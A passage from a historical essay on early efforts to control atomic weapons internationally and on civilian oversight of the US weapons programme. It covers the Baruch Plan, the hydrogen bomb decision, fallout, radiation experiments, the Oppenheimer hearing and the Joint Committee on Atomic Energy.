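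Barnard and colleagues thought this was hopeless for practical reasons as well. One plant of the K-25 type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. The inspectors would need to know as much as the operators and keep up with new research, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. Few good scientists would want so dreary a job. Foreigners asking questions in factories and looking into industrial secrets would cause resentment, probably as much in America as anywhere else.

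The consultants' main objection to relying on inspection was political. If each country had its own plants, each would worry that the others were cheating. That worry would be a reason to cheat, and inspectors could not remove it. The consultants still considered inspection vital, but only once other measures had made the inspectors' job much smaller.

### The Atomic Development Authority

Their answer was to take the dangerous work away from national governments. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. A new UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would have a monopoly on all three. It would:

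- own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and keep looking for new deposits;
- own and run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, including those at Oak Ridge and Hanford;
- conduct the research on nuclear explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of any new route to a bomb;
- license safer activities, such as research reactors, to countries and companies, and lease them the fuel.

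The scheme was feasible because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled uranium would control every later step in making a bomb. Thorium can help to make explosive material, but only if there is already a good supply of uranium.

The monopoly would also make cheating much easier to recognise. Any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation, whereas if countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would have to prove that its purpose was not peaceful. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court, which could ask the government to grant access.

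The consultants also considered what would happen if a government seized the Authority's plants. They did not expect the Authority to defend the plants, and thought any UN guard would be little more than a token. Instead, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. A government that wanted a bomb quickly would have to seize the plants on its own territory, which everyone would notice. The other powers could then seize the plants on their own territory, so the aggressor would not gain much of a lead.

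The length of the warning would depend on what there was to seize. The consultants wanted plants that were hard to misuse and small stockpiles. They estimated that it might take two or three years to make a small number of weapons from material diverted from one of the licensed power reactors.

That estimate relied on denaturing, the plan's weakest technical point. Oppenheimer suggested mixing the leased fuel with another isotope that would spoil it for bombs but not for reactors. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a country could remove the additive with enough effort, and that future discoveries might make the mixture usable in a bomb. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a Department of State press notice of 9 April, Groves had already called together leading Manhattan Project scientists to consider how much safety denaturing offered. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the idea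 as highly speculative and say that history has not borne it out. This was a serious problem because the consultants expected about half of all nuclear power to come from reactors in national or private hands running on denatured fuel. Without denaturing, the Authority would have had to run those reactors too, or return to the intrusive inspection that the plan was supposed to avoid.

The Authority would have been a far better informed overseer than anyone who had reviewed the Manhattan Project, but it would not have been independent of the plants because it would have run them. The consultants therefore wanted another UN body, perhaps the Security Council, to supervise it roughly as congressional committees supervise American agencies. They did not settle what would happen if one of the Council's five permanent members used its veto to protect itself.

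### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the UN commission, and gave him the power to shape policy. Neither Baruch nor the friends he brought in knew much about atomic energy, but Congress and conservatives trusted him. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Truman soon regretted the appointment.

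The plan Baruch presented in June kept the Authority but changed three important things:

- *Punishment.* Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.
- *The order of steps.* The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had revealed anything comparable.
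- *Ownership.* Private industry would mine and refine the uranium, and the Authority would only license or inspect this work.

The third change attracted less attention than the veto, but it seriously weakened the design. A uranium mine outside the Authority's ownership would no longer have been a violation in itself, so inspectors would again have had to judge what people intended to do with the ore.

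The veto dominated the argument, although several well-informed Americans thought the veto was irrelevant. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, cooperation at the UN would collapse anyway. Henry Wallace, by then Secretary of Commerce, added that the other countries would be free to respond however they chose, including by going to war. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

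Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, announced a very different plan on 19 June. Countries would agree not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty coming into force. Breaking the treaty would be a "crime against humanity", but each country would set the penalties in its own law. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of information and monitor compliance, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so the Americans never seriously considered the plan. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians think the Soviets did not expect them to.

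The talks went on for another six months. In the autumn the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, then attacked the plan and Baruch personally before the General Assembly. In December the Commission voted for the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Everyone understood the two abstentions as a veto, because the Commission reported to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block anything.

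### Who would have been exposed, and when

Moving from an American monopoly to international ownership would take years, and each side had to consider what would happen if the other stopped halfway. Barnard and colleagues proposed starting with raw materials, then moving to the production plants and finally to explosives, but left the timetable to negotiators. The table combines their sequence with Baruch's demand for an early survey. The last column is an inference from what each side would have held at each stage.

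| Stage | What the United States still held | What the Soviet Union had disclosed or given up | Who was exposed if the other side stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Negotiating the treaty | Its bombs, plants, uranium and practical know-how | Nothing | The United States, slightly, because it had shared some theory |
| 2. Survey and control of uranium | Its bombs and plants and, until an agreed date, the right to make more bombs | The location and size of its uranium deposits, then control over them | The Soviet Union, heavily |
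| 3. Transfer of plants to the Authority | Its bombs, with the Authority's first plants on American soil | The right to build production plants of its own | The Soviet Union, until the Authority had plants elsewhere |
| 4. Disposal of the bombs | Its experienced workforce and the Authority's plants on its territory | Any national weapons programme | Both, about equally |

The American risk in the first stage was modest. Acheson's committee estimated that the early disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme, and doubted that any such country except Britain and Canada could complete one in five years. The consultants said that if the effort collapsed at any point, the United States would still be in a favourable position.

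This argument was far better suited to persuading the Senate than Stalin. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs for most of the transition. Wallace made much the same criticism to Truman in July. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The survey could also have identified targets for American bombers.

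Gromyko's proposal put disarmament before inspection, so the risk fell on the United States instead. The United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, with no reliable way of finding out what the Soviet Union was building.

A fairer sequence, such as one in which the United States stopped making bombs when the survey began, might have narrowed the gap, but it probably could not have closed it. The two governments disagreed about how much each step was worth. They also faced a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have analysed for arms control in general: inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal enough to endanger the other. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied Washington without seeming to Moscow like a threat to its existence.

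### Stalin, the American lead and the Cold War

The simplest explanation for the failure is that Stalin wanted a bomb. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building one, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb" and knew that Truman would not give up his. Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans would dominate any international authority, which was reasonable because the United States usually won votes at the UN in 1946.

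This explanation is probably right, if incomplete, but historians have much less evidence about Soviet decisions than American ones. Stalin was also never offered terms that treated the two sides equally, so his refusal of the Baruch Plan doesn't by itself show that he would have refused a fairer deal. Other evidence, especially his hostility to inspection, suggests that he would have.

American leaders were also reluctant to give up the bomb. They had brought most of their army home, and the bomb seemed the best way to stop a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Many also expected it to help in diplomacy. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that there should be either an enforceable agreement outlawing atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its dependable allies. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required substantial concessions, partly because they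 expected the American lead to last for decades. The United States did propose to give up its monopoly eventually, and some of the people behind the proposal plainly meant it, but by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement.

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union worsened throughout, as they quarrelled over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. In February 1946 news of Soviet atomic spying broke, and the diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow, arguing that cooperation with the Soviet government was futile. Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech in March, the same month the consultants finished their report. By 1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks.

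The Cold War made every step in the table look more dangerous. Two friendlier governments would still have faced the problem of who should go first, though they might have been willing to take more risk.

### What Zaidi and Dafoe did and found

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons on governing other powerful technologies, including AI. They relied mostly on the work of other historians, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, and also used some original documents. They state each lesson as a general claim and then give the historical evidence for it.

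They are careful about what this method can show. There was only one attempt to control the bomb, and a single shock might have changed how it ended. They therefore put less weight on the outcome than on how people formed beliefs, used information and made decisions along the way. They also warn that the account leans heavily towards the United States because historians know less about the Soviet side. Their main findings are:

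- Radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed.
- Supporters of control have very different motives, and their views shift. Hard-headed nationalists may be essential allies, but they give up quickly.
- Secrecy gives power to whoever controls the information, and leads to worse decisions.
- Public opinion matters, but it is often confused and easy to manipulate.
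- Technical experts can shape proposals if they understand politics. Many of the atomic scientists did not, and the appointment of Baruch caught them unprepared.
- Governments muddle through. Egos, rivalries between departments and domestic politics affected the American plan at least as much as strategy did.
- A workable agreement is hard to reach, and even trying for one carries risks. Byrnes, for example, offended Britain and France by bargaining directly with Moscow.
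- Violent solutions can gain support. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war.

They conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Better-informed and more open policymaking would probably not have led to an agreement. They think only a very different history might have done so, for example one in which the Soviet Union was content with junior status (perhaps because Stalin had died in 1945), the two powers had fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia or were military equals, their leaders worried far more about an arms race, or an American attack or threat stopped the Soviet programme.

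### Did secrecy make a difference?

Two of these findings are in tension. If secrecy was so harmful, better information should have improved the chances of control, yet Zaidi and Dafoe think it would hardly have helped.

The evidence that secrecy harmed decisions is strong. From November 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb, but they needed less than four. Bush and Conant's 1944 estimate was off by only about a year, though the project's compartmentalization had kept them and Szilard from challenging Groves properly. Groves was confident partly because of a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. He could not mention it, so his critics could not point out its weaknesses. Truman took his view of the American nuclear monopoly from Groves.

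Secrecy also confused the people who would have had to fight an atomic war. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs, including reserves. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were.

The public did not understand the issue well enough to judge it. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 per cent believed that the United States could not keep the secret for long. Scientists tried to explain that there was no single secret to keep, but the belief persisted. News reports about spying in February 1946 then made any sharing look like surrender. Some officials preferred the public not to know too much. A later report for the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that it could be dangerous to impress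 the horrors of future war on people in democracies while people in police states remained unaware of them.

Openness also helped the Soviet programme through the Smyth Report, which Groves himself had wanted to publish. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem that had poisoned the Hanford reactors. Groves removed the passage from the second edition, and the Soviets noticed the cut when they compared the two.

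More accurate information might not have made American leaders more cooperative, either. If Truman had known in 1946 that the Soviets were three years from a bomb, he might have tried harder for an agreement, but he might also have built bombs faster or listened to the generals who wanted to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves suggest that credible news of Soviet progress could have led to war.

So the two findings are compatible. Secrecy made American policy worse, but by 1946 a better policy would still have needed Stalin's consent to inspection. Better information might have made a large difference only if it had persuaded leaders to take the arms race seriously, which is one of the conditions that Zaidi and Dafoe think could have changed the result. Most American policymakers were looking no more than about ten years ahead and expected the United States to stay ahead throughout that period.

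The argument that secrecy hurt the chances of international control is stronger for 1944 than for 1946. When Bohr made his appeals in 1944, the bomb had not been built or used, Baruch was not yet involved, and the United States and the Soviet Union were still fighting on the same side. Because the project remained secret, serious work on control began only after August 1945, which left about ten months to produce the plan that Baruch took to the UN. An earlier approach might have failed anyway, since the Soviet Union already had a small bomb programme and was spying on the American one. But telling Stalin that the project existed would have revealed little that his spies had not, and Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea without finding out how he would respond.

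## Did civilian control in the United States make the weapons programme accountable?

Civilian control made the American weapons programme only partly accountable. From 1947 civilians ran the programme, and a committee of Congress knew a great deal about it and could block parts of it. This was far more oversight than the Manhattan Project had. But most of the committee's members wanted more weapons sooner, and the law that created the committee also kept nearly everything about the weapons secret from everyone else.

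### Two bills

The people who had run the wartime arrangements also proposed the first plan to replace them. War Department lawyers drafted a bill from a proposal by Bush and Conant, the Interim Committee revised it, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945. The May–Johnson bill would have put atomic energy under part-time commissioners whom the President could remove only in limited circumstances. A powerful administrator and a deputy, either of whom could be a military officer, would have managed daily operations. Anyone who broke the security rules would have faced up to ten years in prison.

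Scientists campaigned against the bill, especially at the Chicago laboratory where Szilard had organised his petition. They expected the Army to dominate the part-time commissioners and feared the secrecy penalties. Truman had asked for the bill but privately withdrew his support in November. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 history of atomic oversight in Congress, the White House worried that the bill gave the military too much power at the President's expense. Truman was defending his own authority over the bomb rather than the public's.

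Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill on 20 December. It provided for five full-time civilian commissioners whom the President could dismiss. McMahon presented the choice as one between civilian and military control. This was politically effective but not quite accurate, since the May–Johnson bill also allowed civilians to be in charge.

News of Soviet spying in February 1946 made McMahon's bill much stricter, and a section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". When the House debated the bill in July, members talked mostly about patents and private business, and said nothing about the new committee that was supposed to oversee the programme. Clare Boothe Luce, a Connecticut Republican, said many members were torn between distaste for the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for national security.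 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The Act cut Britain off from American atomic information. Nobody had shown McMahon the Quebec Agreement, and he told Churchill in 1952 that he would never have written the Act if he had seen the agreement.

### What the Atomic Energy Act created

The Act set up four bodies:

| Body | Members | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Five civilians, chosen by the President and confirmed by the Senate | Owned the fissile material and the main plants, and developed and built the weapons |
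| General Advisory Committee | Nine scientists and engineers, chosen by the President | Advised the Commission on scientific and technical questions |
| Military Liaison Committee | Representatives of the armed forces | Advised the Commission on defence |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Nine senators and nine representatives, with at most five of each nine from one party | Oversaw the Commission and handled all atomic legislation |

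Normally, committees in each house of Congress draft separate bills and then bargain over the differences. The Joint Committee, unlike any other in Congress, wrote one bill for both houses, and its own members did the bargaining if the houses still disagreed. The law required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's atomic work. The committee had about 20 staff at a time when most committees were limited to four professionals and six clerks.

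The Act also created a category of information called Restricted Data, which covered all information on making or using atomic weapons and on producing fissile material. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, until the government decides to release it, whereas most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. On this reading of the law, a physicist with no government job who worked out a bomb design at home would have produced a state secret.

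Civilian control is different from public accountability. It means that civilians give the orders and military officers carry them out, and it was worth having because it protects a country from being ruled by its army. But Roosevelt, Stimson and Bush were civilians, and they had run the Manhattan Project without telling Congress or the voters what it was. The 1946 Act put civilians in charge of the weapons, and its Restricted Data rules greatly limited what they would have to explain.

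### The scientists' advice on the hydrogen bomb

The Joint Committee was fairly passive until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Soon after Truman announced the test on 23 September, Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, proposed a response in a memorandum to his colleagues. Strauss wrote in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that this memorandum had started the debate about the "super", a bomb that Los Alamos scientists had first suggested during the war. Truman had apparently not heard of the super until early October, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

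The super, or hydrogen bomb, gets much of its energy from joining light nuclei rather than splitting heavy ones. In the design then under discussion, an ordinary atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. The design would probably need tritium, a still heavier form that ignites more easily, to start the reaction. Unlike uranium-235, deuterium is cheap and has no critical mass that limits how much a bomb can safely contain, so a designer could make the explosion bigger by adding more.

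The Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, with Oppenheimer in the chair, and talked to diplomats, intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before writing their report. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It expected the bomb to be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones and able to devastate hundreds of square miles. None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme.

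They objected to the super because it was too big for any target except a large population, but they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they asked for studies of how to produce more fissile material and urged more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex calling for an unqualified commitment. They wrote that a super "might become a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. They argued that if the Soviets used one, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

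Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon more harshly in a minority annex, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the President to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, which would make most of the case for American restraint depend on the Soviet reply. They came closer than anyone else who gave official advice on the super to speaking for the people it would kill, arguing that nobody who granted dignity to a human being, "even if he happens to be a resident of an enemy country", could justify using such a weapon.

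Their proposal also offered a way round the inspection problem that had sunk the Baruch Plan. The whole committee agreed that only a test could give anyone confidence that a super would work. Fermi and Rabi thought the United States could probably detect a test in another country from outside its borders. It could therefore check, at least roughly, whether the Soviet Union was keeping a pledge not to build supers, without putting inspectors in Soviet factories. A government could still have cheated by preparing everything up to the test, and Stalin might have refused the offer, but American officials never made it.

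### The Commission divides and the Joint Committee pushes

The Commission usually decided on new weapons itself after consulting the Defense Department, but this time it passed the decision to the President. Lilienthal (1949), its chairman, sent Truman a memorandum on 9 November, which the State Department later published in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*. Three commissioners, Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, advised against developing the super for now. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction. If that failed, they wanted the United States to go ahead, provided the Defense Department agreed, and to announce it publicly.

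Dean argued that renouncing the super might give the Soviet Union a monopoly and would alarm America's friends in western Europe. Lilienthal thought Americans already relied too much on atomic bombs as a cheap answer to military problems, and that the super would strengthen the illusion that such an answer existed. Smyth pointed out that a decision to wait was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

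All five commissioners accepted that the general principles were so well known that public discussion would give nothing away, and that the Russians already knew the ideas. These technical points weakened the case for secrecy. The commissioners also expected a public discussion whatever happened, and wanted Truman to start it with the facts.

They asked for an early decision because the Joint Committee was about to act. Some of its members had just visited Berkeley and Los Alamos and, according to Lilienthal, came back enthusiastic for an immediate programme at the highest priority. McMahon, who by then chaired the committee, planned a closed meeting within weeks. He also sent Truman a top-secret letter in which he attacked the arguments against a crash programme and called the decision "one of the gravest ever to confront an American president".

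The Joint Chiefs of Staff also supported development. In a memorandum that the State Department later published, they said the military considerations "decisively outweigh" any social, psychological or moral objections. They also wanted every decision about the weapon classified at the highest level, the opposite of what the commissioners had advised.

### Truman's decision

Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him as a special committee of the National Security Council. They met him on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal explained his doubts, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and the meeting ended after about seven minutes. According to History Today, Truman had complained that the military was rushing him into the bomb, though his own mind appears to have been more or less made up.

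That day Truman announced that he had told the Commission to keep working on every kind of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb. *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) made this sound like routine work. The advisory committee had wanted the public statement to explain how destructive the bomb would be and say that it had no known peaceful use, but Truman's statement did neither. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, now in the *President's Secretary's Files*, Truman (1950) ordered officials to release nothing more about the weapon without his approval.

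Officially, Truman had approved only a study of whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible. In a passage quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the paper that led to his decision raised the question of whether even a feasibility programme would prejudge the larger choices to come. It almost certainly would, because the scientists had already explained that the only way to find out if the bomb was feasible was to build one and set it off.

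The public and nearly all of Congress had no part in the decision. Officials could legally exclude them under the Restricted Data rules, and the usual justification was that open debate would help the Soviets. Americans first learned of the super by accident on 1 November, when Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, mentioned it on television while arguing for tighter secrecy. Experts first discussed it openly after Truman had decided. In March 1950 Commission officials had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* burned because of an article on the super by the physicist Hans Bethe that mostly repeated published science. The Joint Committee issued a public booklet, *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), later that year, when the policy was already in force.

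Truman may still have made the right choice. The majority annex doubted that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within ten years, but they tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design both, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. A more open review might well have reached the same decision, but it would have had to answer the Fermi–Rabi proposal.

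The United States exploded its first hydrogen device, called Mike, in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, three days before a presidential election. The device released the energy of about ten million tons of TNT and destroyed the island it stood on. Voters did not know about the test when they elected Dwight Eisenhower. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Official History of the USAEC 1950-60* describes how the Commission then sent its secretary, Roy Snapp, to brief him in secret.

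### Fallout

The Commission both ran the weapons tests and decided whether they were safe. It had never given health research much weight. During the war, biology and medicine had mostly served industrial safety, and physicists and chemists dominated the new Commission. *Atomic Shield*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan, records that the Commission's first director of biology and medicine did not start until October 1947.

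From 1951 to 1962 the Commission exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada. The explosions released radioactive iodine, which settled on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank it, especially children. The Commission repeatedly told people living downwind that the tests posed no danger to them. After Kodak found that fallout was fogging its film and threatened to sue, the Commission agreed to tell film manufacturers about upcoming tests, but nobody gave dairy farmers a similar warning.

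An estimate based on a 1997 National Cancer Institute study put the number of extra thyroid cancers from Nevada Test Site fallout at about 49,000 over the lifetimes of those exposed, with an uncertainty range of about 11,000 to 212,000. People living near the site sued, and in 1984 a federal judge found the government liable for some of their cancers. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because the law protects agencies from being sued over policy choices. Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990.

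The worst single accident was the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, when the Commission and the military exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory that the United States governed on behalf of the United Nations. The designers expected about six megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the yield. The forecast winds had also become less favourable during the night, but the commanders went ahead. They had not evacuated the inhabited atolls to the east, although the Navy had moved the people of Rongelap for much smaller tests in 1946.

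The doses in this table are early estimates by American doctors, except the fishermen's, which Japanese researchers worked out. Without treatment, roughly 400 rads over a short time kills about half of those who receive it.

| Group | People | Estimated dose (rads) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Islanders on Rongelap | 64 | 175 |
| Rongelap islanders visiting Ailinginae | 18 | 69 |
| Islanders on Utirik | 157 | 14 |
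| American servicemen on Rongerik | 28 | 78 |
| Crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat | 23 | 170 to 600 |

The people on Rongelap waited about two days for evacuation while ash fell on their houses and into their water. Many suffered nausea, burns and hair loss. The Commission announced on 11 March that there were no burns and that everyone was well. The *Lucky Dragon* reached port three days later with a sick crew, and the story became international news. Its radio operator died in September, which Japanese doctors blamed on radiation and American officials on hepatitis. The Rongelap islanders went home in 1957 with official approval, and many who had been small children in 1954 later developed thyroid tumours. The community left again in 1985 because it no longer believed the island was safe.

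Officials spent nearly a year deciding what to tell Americans about fallout from weapons of this size. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 235th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), dated 3 February, Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson says that the draft statement would not be very reassuring. Strauss, who now chaired the Commission, replies that it would be reassuring compared with the "scare stuff" in the newspapers. According to the version published on 15 February, Bravo had dangerously contaminated about 7,000 square miles.

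The Joint Committee deserves some credit for holding long public hearings on fallout in 1957, with evidence from outside scientists as well as the Commission's own. The hearings did much to inform the public, but they came six years after the Nevada tests began. The Marshallese, who could not vote for anyone on the committee, petitioned the United Nations in April 1954 to stop the tests in their islands, but the United States continued testing there until 1958.

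### Experiments on people

The government also exposed some people to radiation on purpose. In November 1993 the journalist Eileen Welsome identified several patients whom doctors had injected with plutonium in the 1940s. President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments two months later, and it reported in October 1995.

The committee found that government agencies had sponsored several thousand radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers that were unlikely to hurt anyone, and some contributed to modern medicine. But between 1945 and 1947 doctors working for the bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to find out how quickly the body excreted it, and so set safety limits for workers. The committee concluded that, with one possible exception, nobody had told the patients that they were taking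 part in an experiment of no benefit to them. The last injection came in July 1947, after the civilian Commission had taken charge. From 1963 the Commission paid for researchers to irradiate the testicles of 131 prisoners in Oregon and Washington State. The men signed consent forms, but the committee doubted that they had properly understood the risks.

Secrecy protected the officials responsible for human experiments. In April 1947 a Commission memorandum ordered staff to keep secret any document on the experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". These concerns were unrelated to the Soviet Union. The Commission's general manager wrote that year that doctors should obtain patients' consent, but the first outside committee to check, almost 50 years later, found little sign that the rule had reached the researchers.

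### Oppenheimer's hearing

The scientists on the General Advisory Committee were among the few people with both the knowledge and the freedom to criticise the weapons programme. In 1954 the government made an example of the best known of them, J. Robert Oppenheimer, by revoking his security clearance.

William Borden had been the Joint Committee's staff director under McMahon and a strong supporter of the hydrogen bomb. In November 1953 he wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Eisenhower suspended Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Kenneth Nichols, the Commission's general manager and Groves's wartime deputy, drew up the charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

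A three-member board questioned Oppenheimer and other witnesses for about four weeks in April and May 1954. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* includes part of the transcript. When Oppenheimer said that his committee's opposition had not been permanent or unqualified, the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, read him the majority annex's statement that a super should never be produced. Oppenheimer admitted that the committee had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort. He had to defend confidential advice that the government had asked him for, with his career under threat.

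Many of Oppenheimer's former colleagues spoke up for him, including Lilienthal, Conant and Fermi. Rabi testified that Oppenheimer was only a consultant, and "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The board accepted that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against him. The Commission upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June, the day before his contract ended, with Smyth dissenting.

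The Commission's majority said its decision rested on Oppenheimer's character and associations rather than his opinions on the bomb. The claim had some basis, because Oppenheimer admitted having lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviets. But Groves had known about the lie during the war and kept him on. Probably no one would have reopened the matter a decade later if Oppenheimer had not made enemies over the super. In 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the 1954 decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

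### The Progressive case

The rules on Restricted Data also applied to outsiders. Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training and no access to secrets, spent several months in 1978 working out how a hydrogen bomb functions. He read encyclopaedias and published articles, toured weapons plants and interviewed people in the industry. He wanted to show that secrecy about the bomb did more to prevent public debate than to stop other countries from building one. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his findings.

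In March 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. It argued that the article contained Restricted Data, even though Morland had assembled it from unclassified sources. American courts almost never let the government block a publication in advance, but Judge Robert Warren granted the request. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to a nuclear war and could not be undone.

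The government dropped its suit in September, after a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, with much of the same information. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No higher court has ruled on whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret.

Warren's worry was reasonable, because some details would help someone build a bomb. But a citizen does not need to know how to ignite deuterium to have an opinion on whether to build hydrogen bombs. The advisory committee had made this distinction in 1949, when it suggested telling the public about the weapon's destructive power but not about the ignition method or the use of tritium.

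### The case for the Joint Committee

The Joint Committee is the best evidence that closed oversight can work. The CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (2005) notes that Senator Mike Mansfield wanted Congress to supervise the intelligence agencies in the same way. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested the same model. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called the Joint Committee probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

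The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was certainly informed about the weapons programme. Stuart Symington served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

The committee could also say no to the Commission. From 1951 the Commission had to put certain proposals before the committee and wait before acting on them. For example, sharing Restricted Data with another country required a wait of 30 days while Congress was in session. The committee also wrote the laws that authorised much of the Commission's work, and its senators held the hearings on new commissioners. When its members agreed, the rest of Congress nearly always followed, even against the President.

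The committee's clearest failure was its lack of independence, because it was badly placed to review decisions it had helped to make. Green and Rosenthal thought its defining feature was its "positive sense of mission", which was to expand atomic energy. It usually used its power to demand more bombs, reactors and nuclear submarines. Symington was shocked at how close it was to the Commission and the Pentagon, and especially at the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission.

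The committee also did poorly on the fourth test. Its members answered to voters at home, but those voters could not see most of what it did. The rest of Congress could not see it either. Congress received a single agreed bill and had little of the information it needed to propose an alternative. Green and Rosenthal concluded that the committee was largely free from direct accountability even to Congress. Other members of Congress accepted this for years, partly because few of them knew or cared much about the subject.

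Public concern about nuclear power changed that in the 1970s. Critics of the Commission said it could not both promote reactors and regulate their safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons production. Common Cause, a campaign group, called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" in 1976, and liberal Democrats in the House stripped it of its powers in January 1977. Congress formally abolished it on 5 August 1977 and divided its work among ordinary committees. More members could now question the weapons programme, but none of these committees had the Joint Committee's combination of expertise, information and power over both houses.

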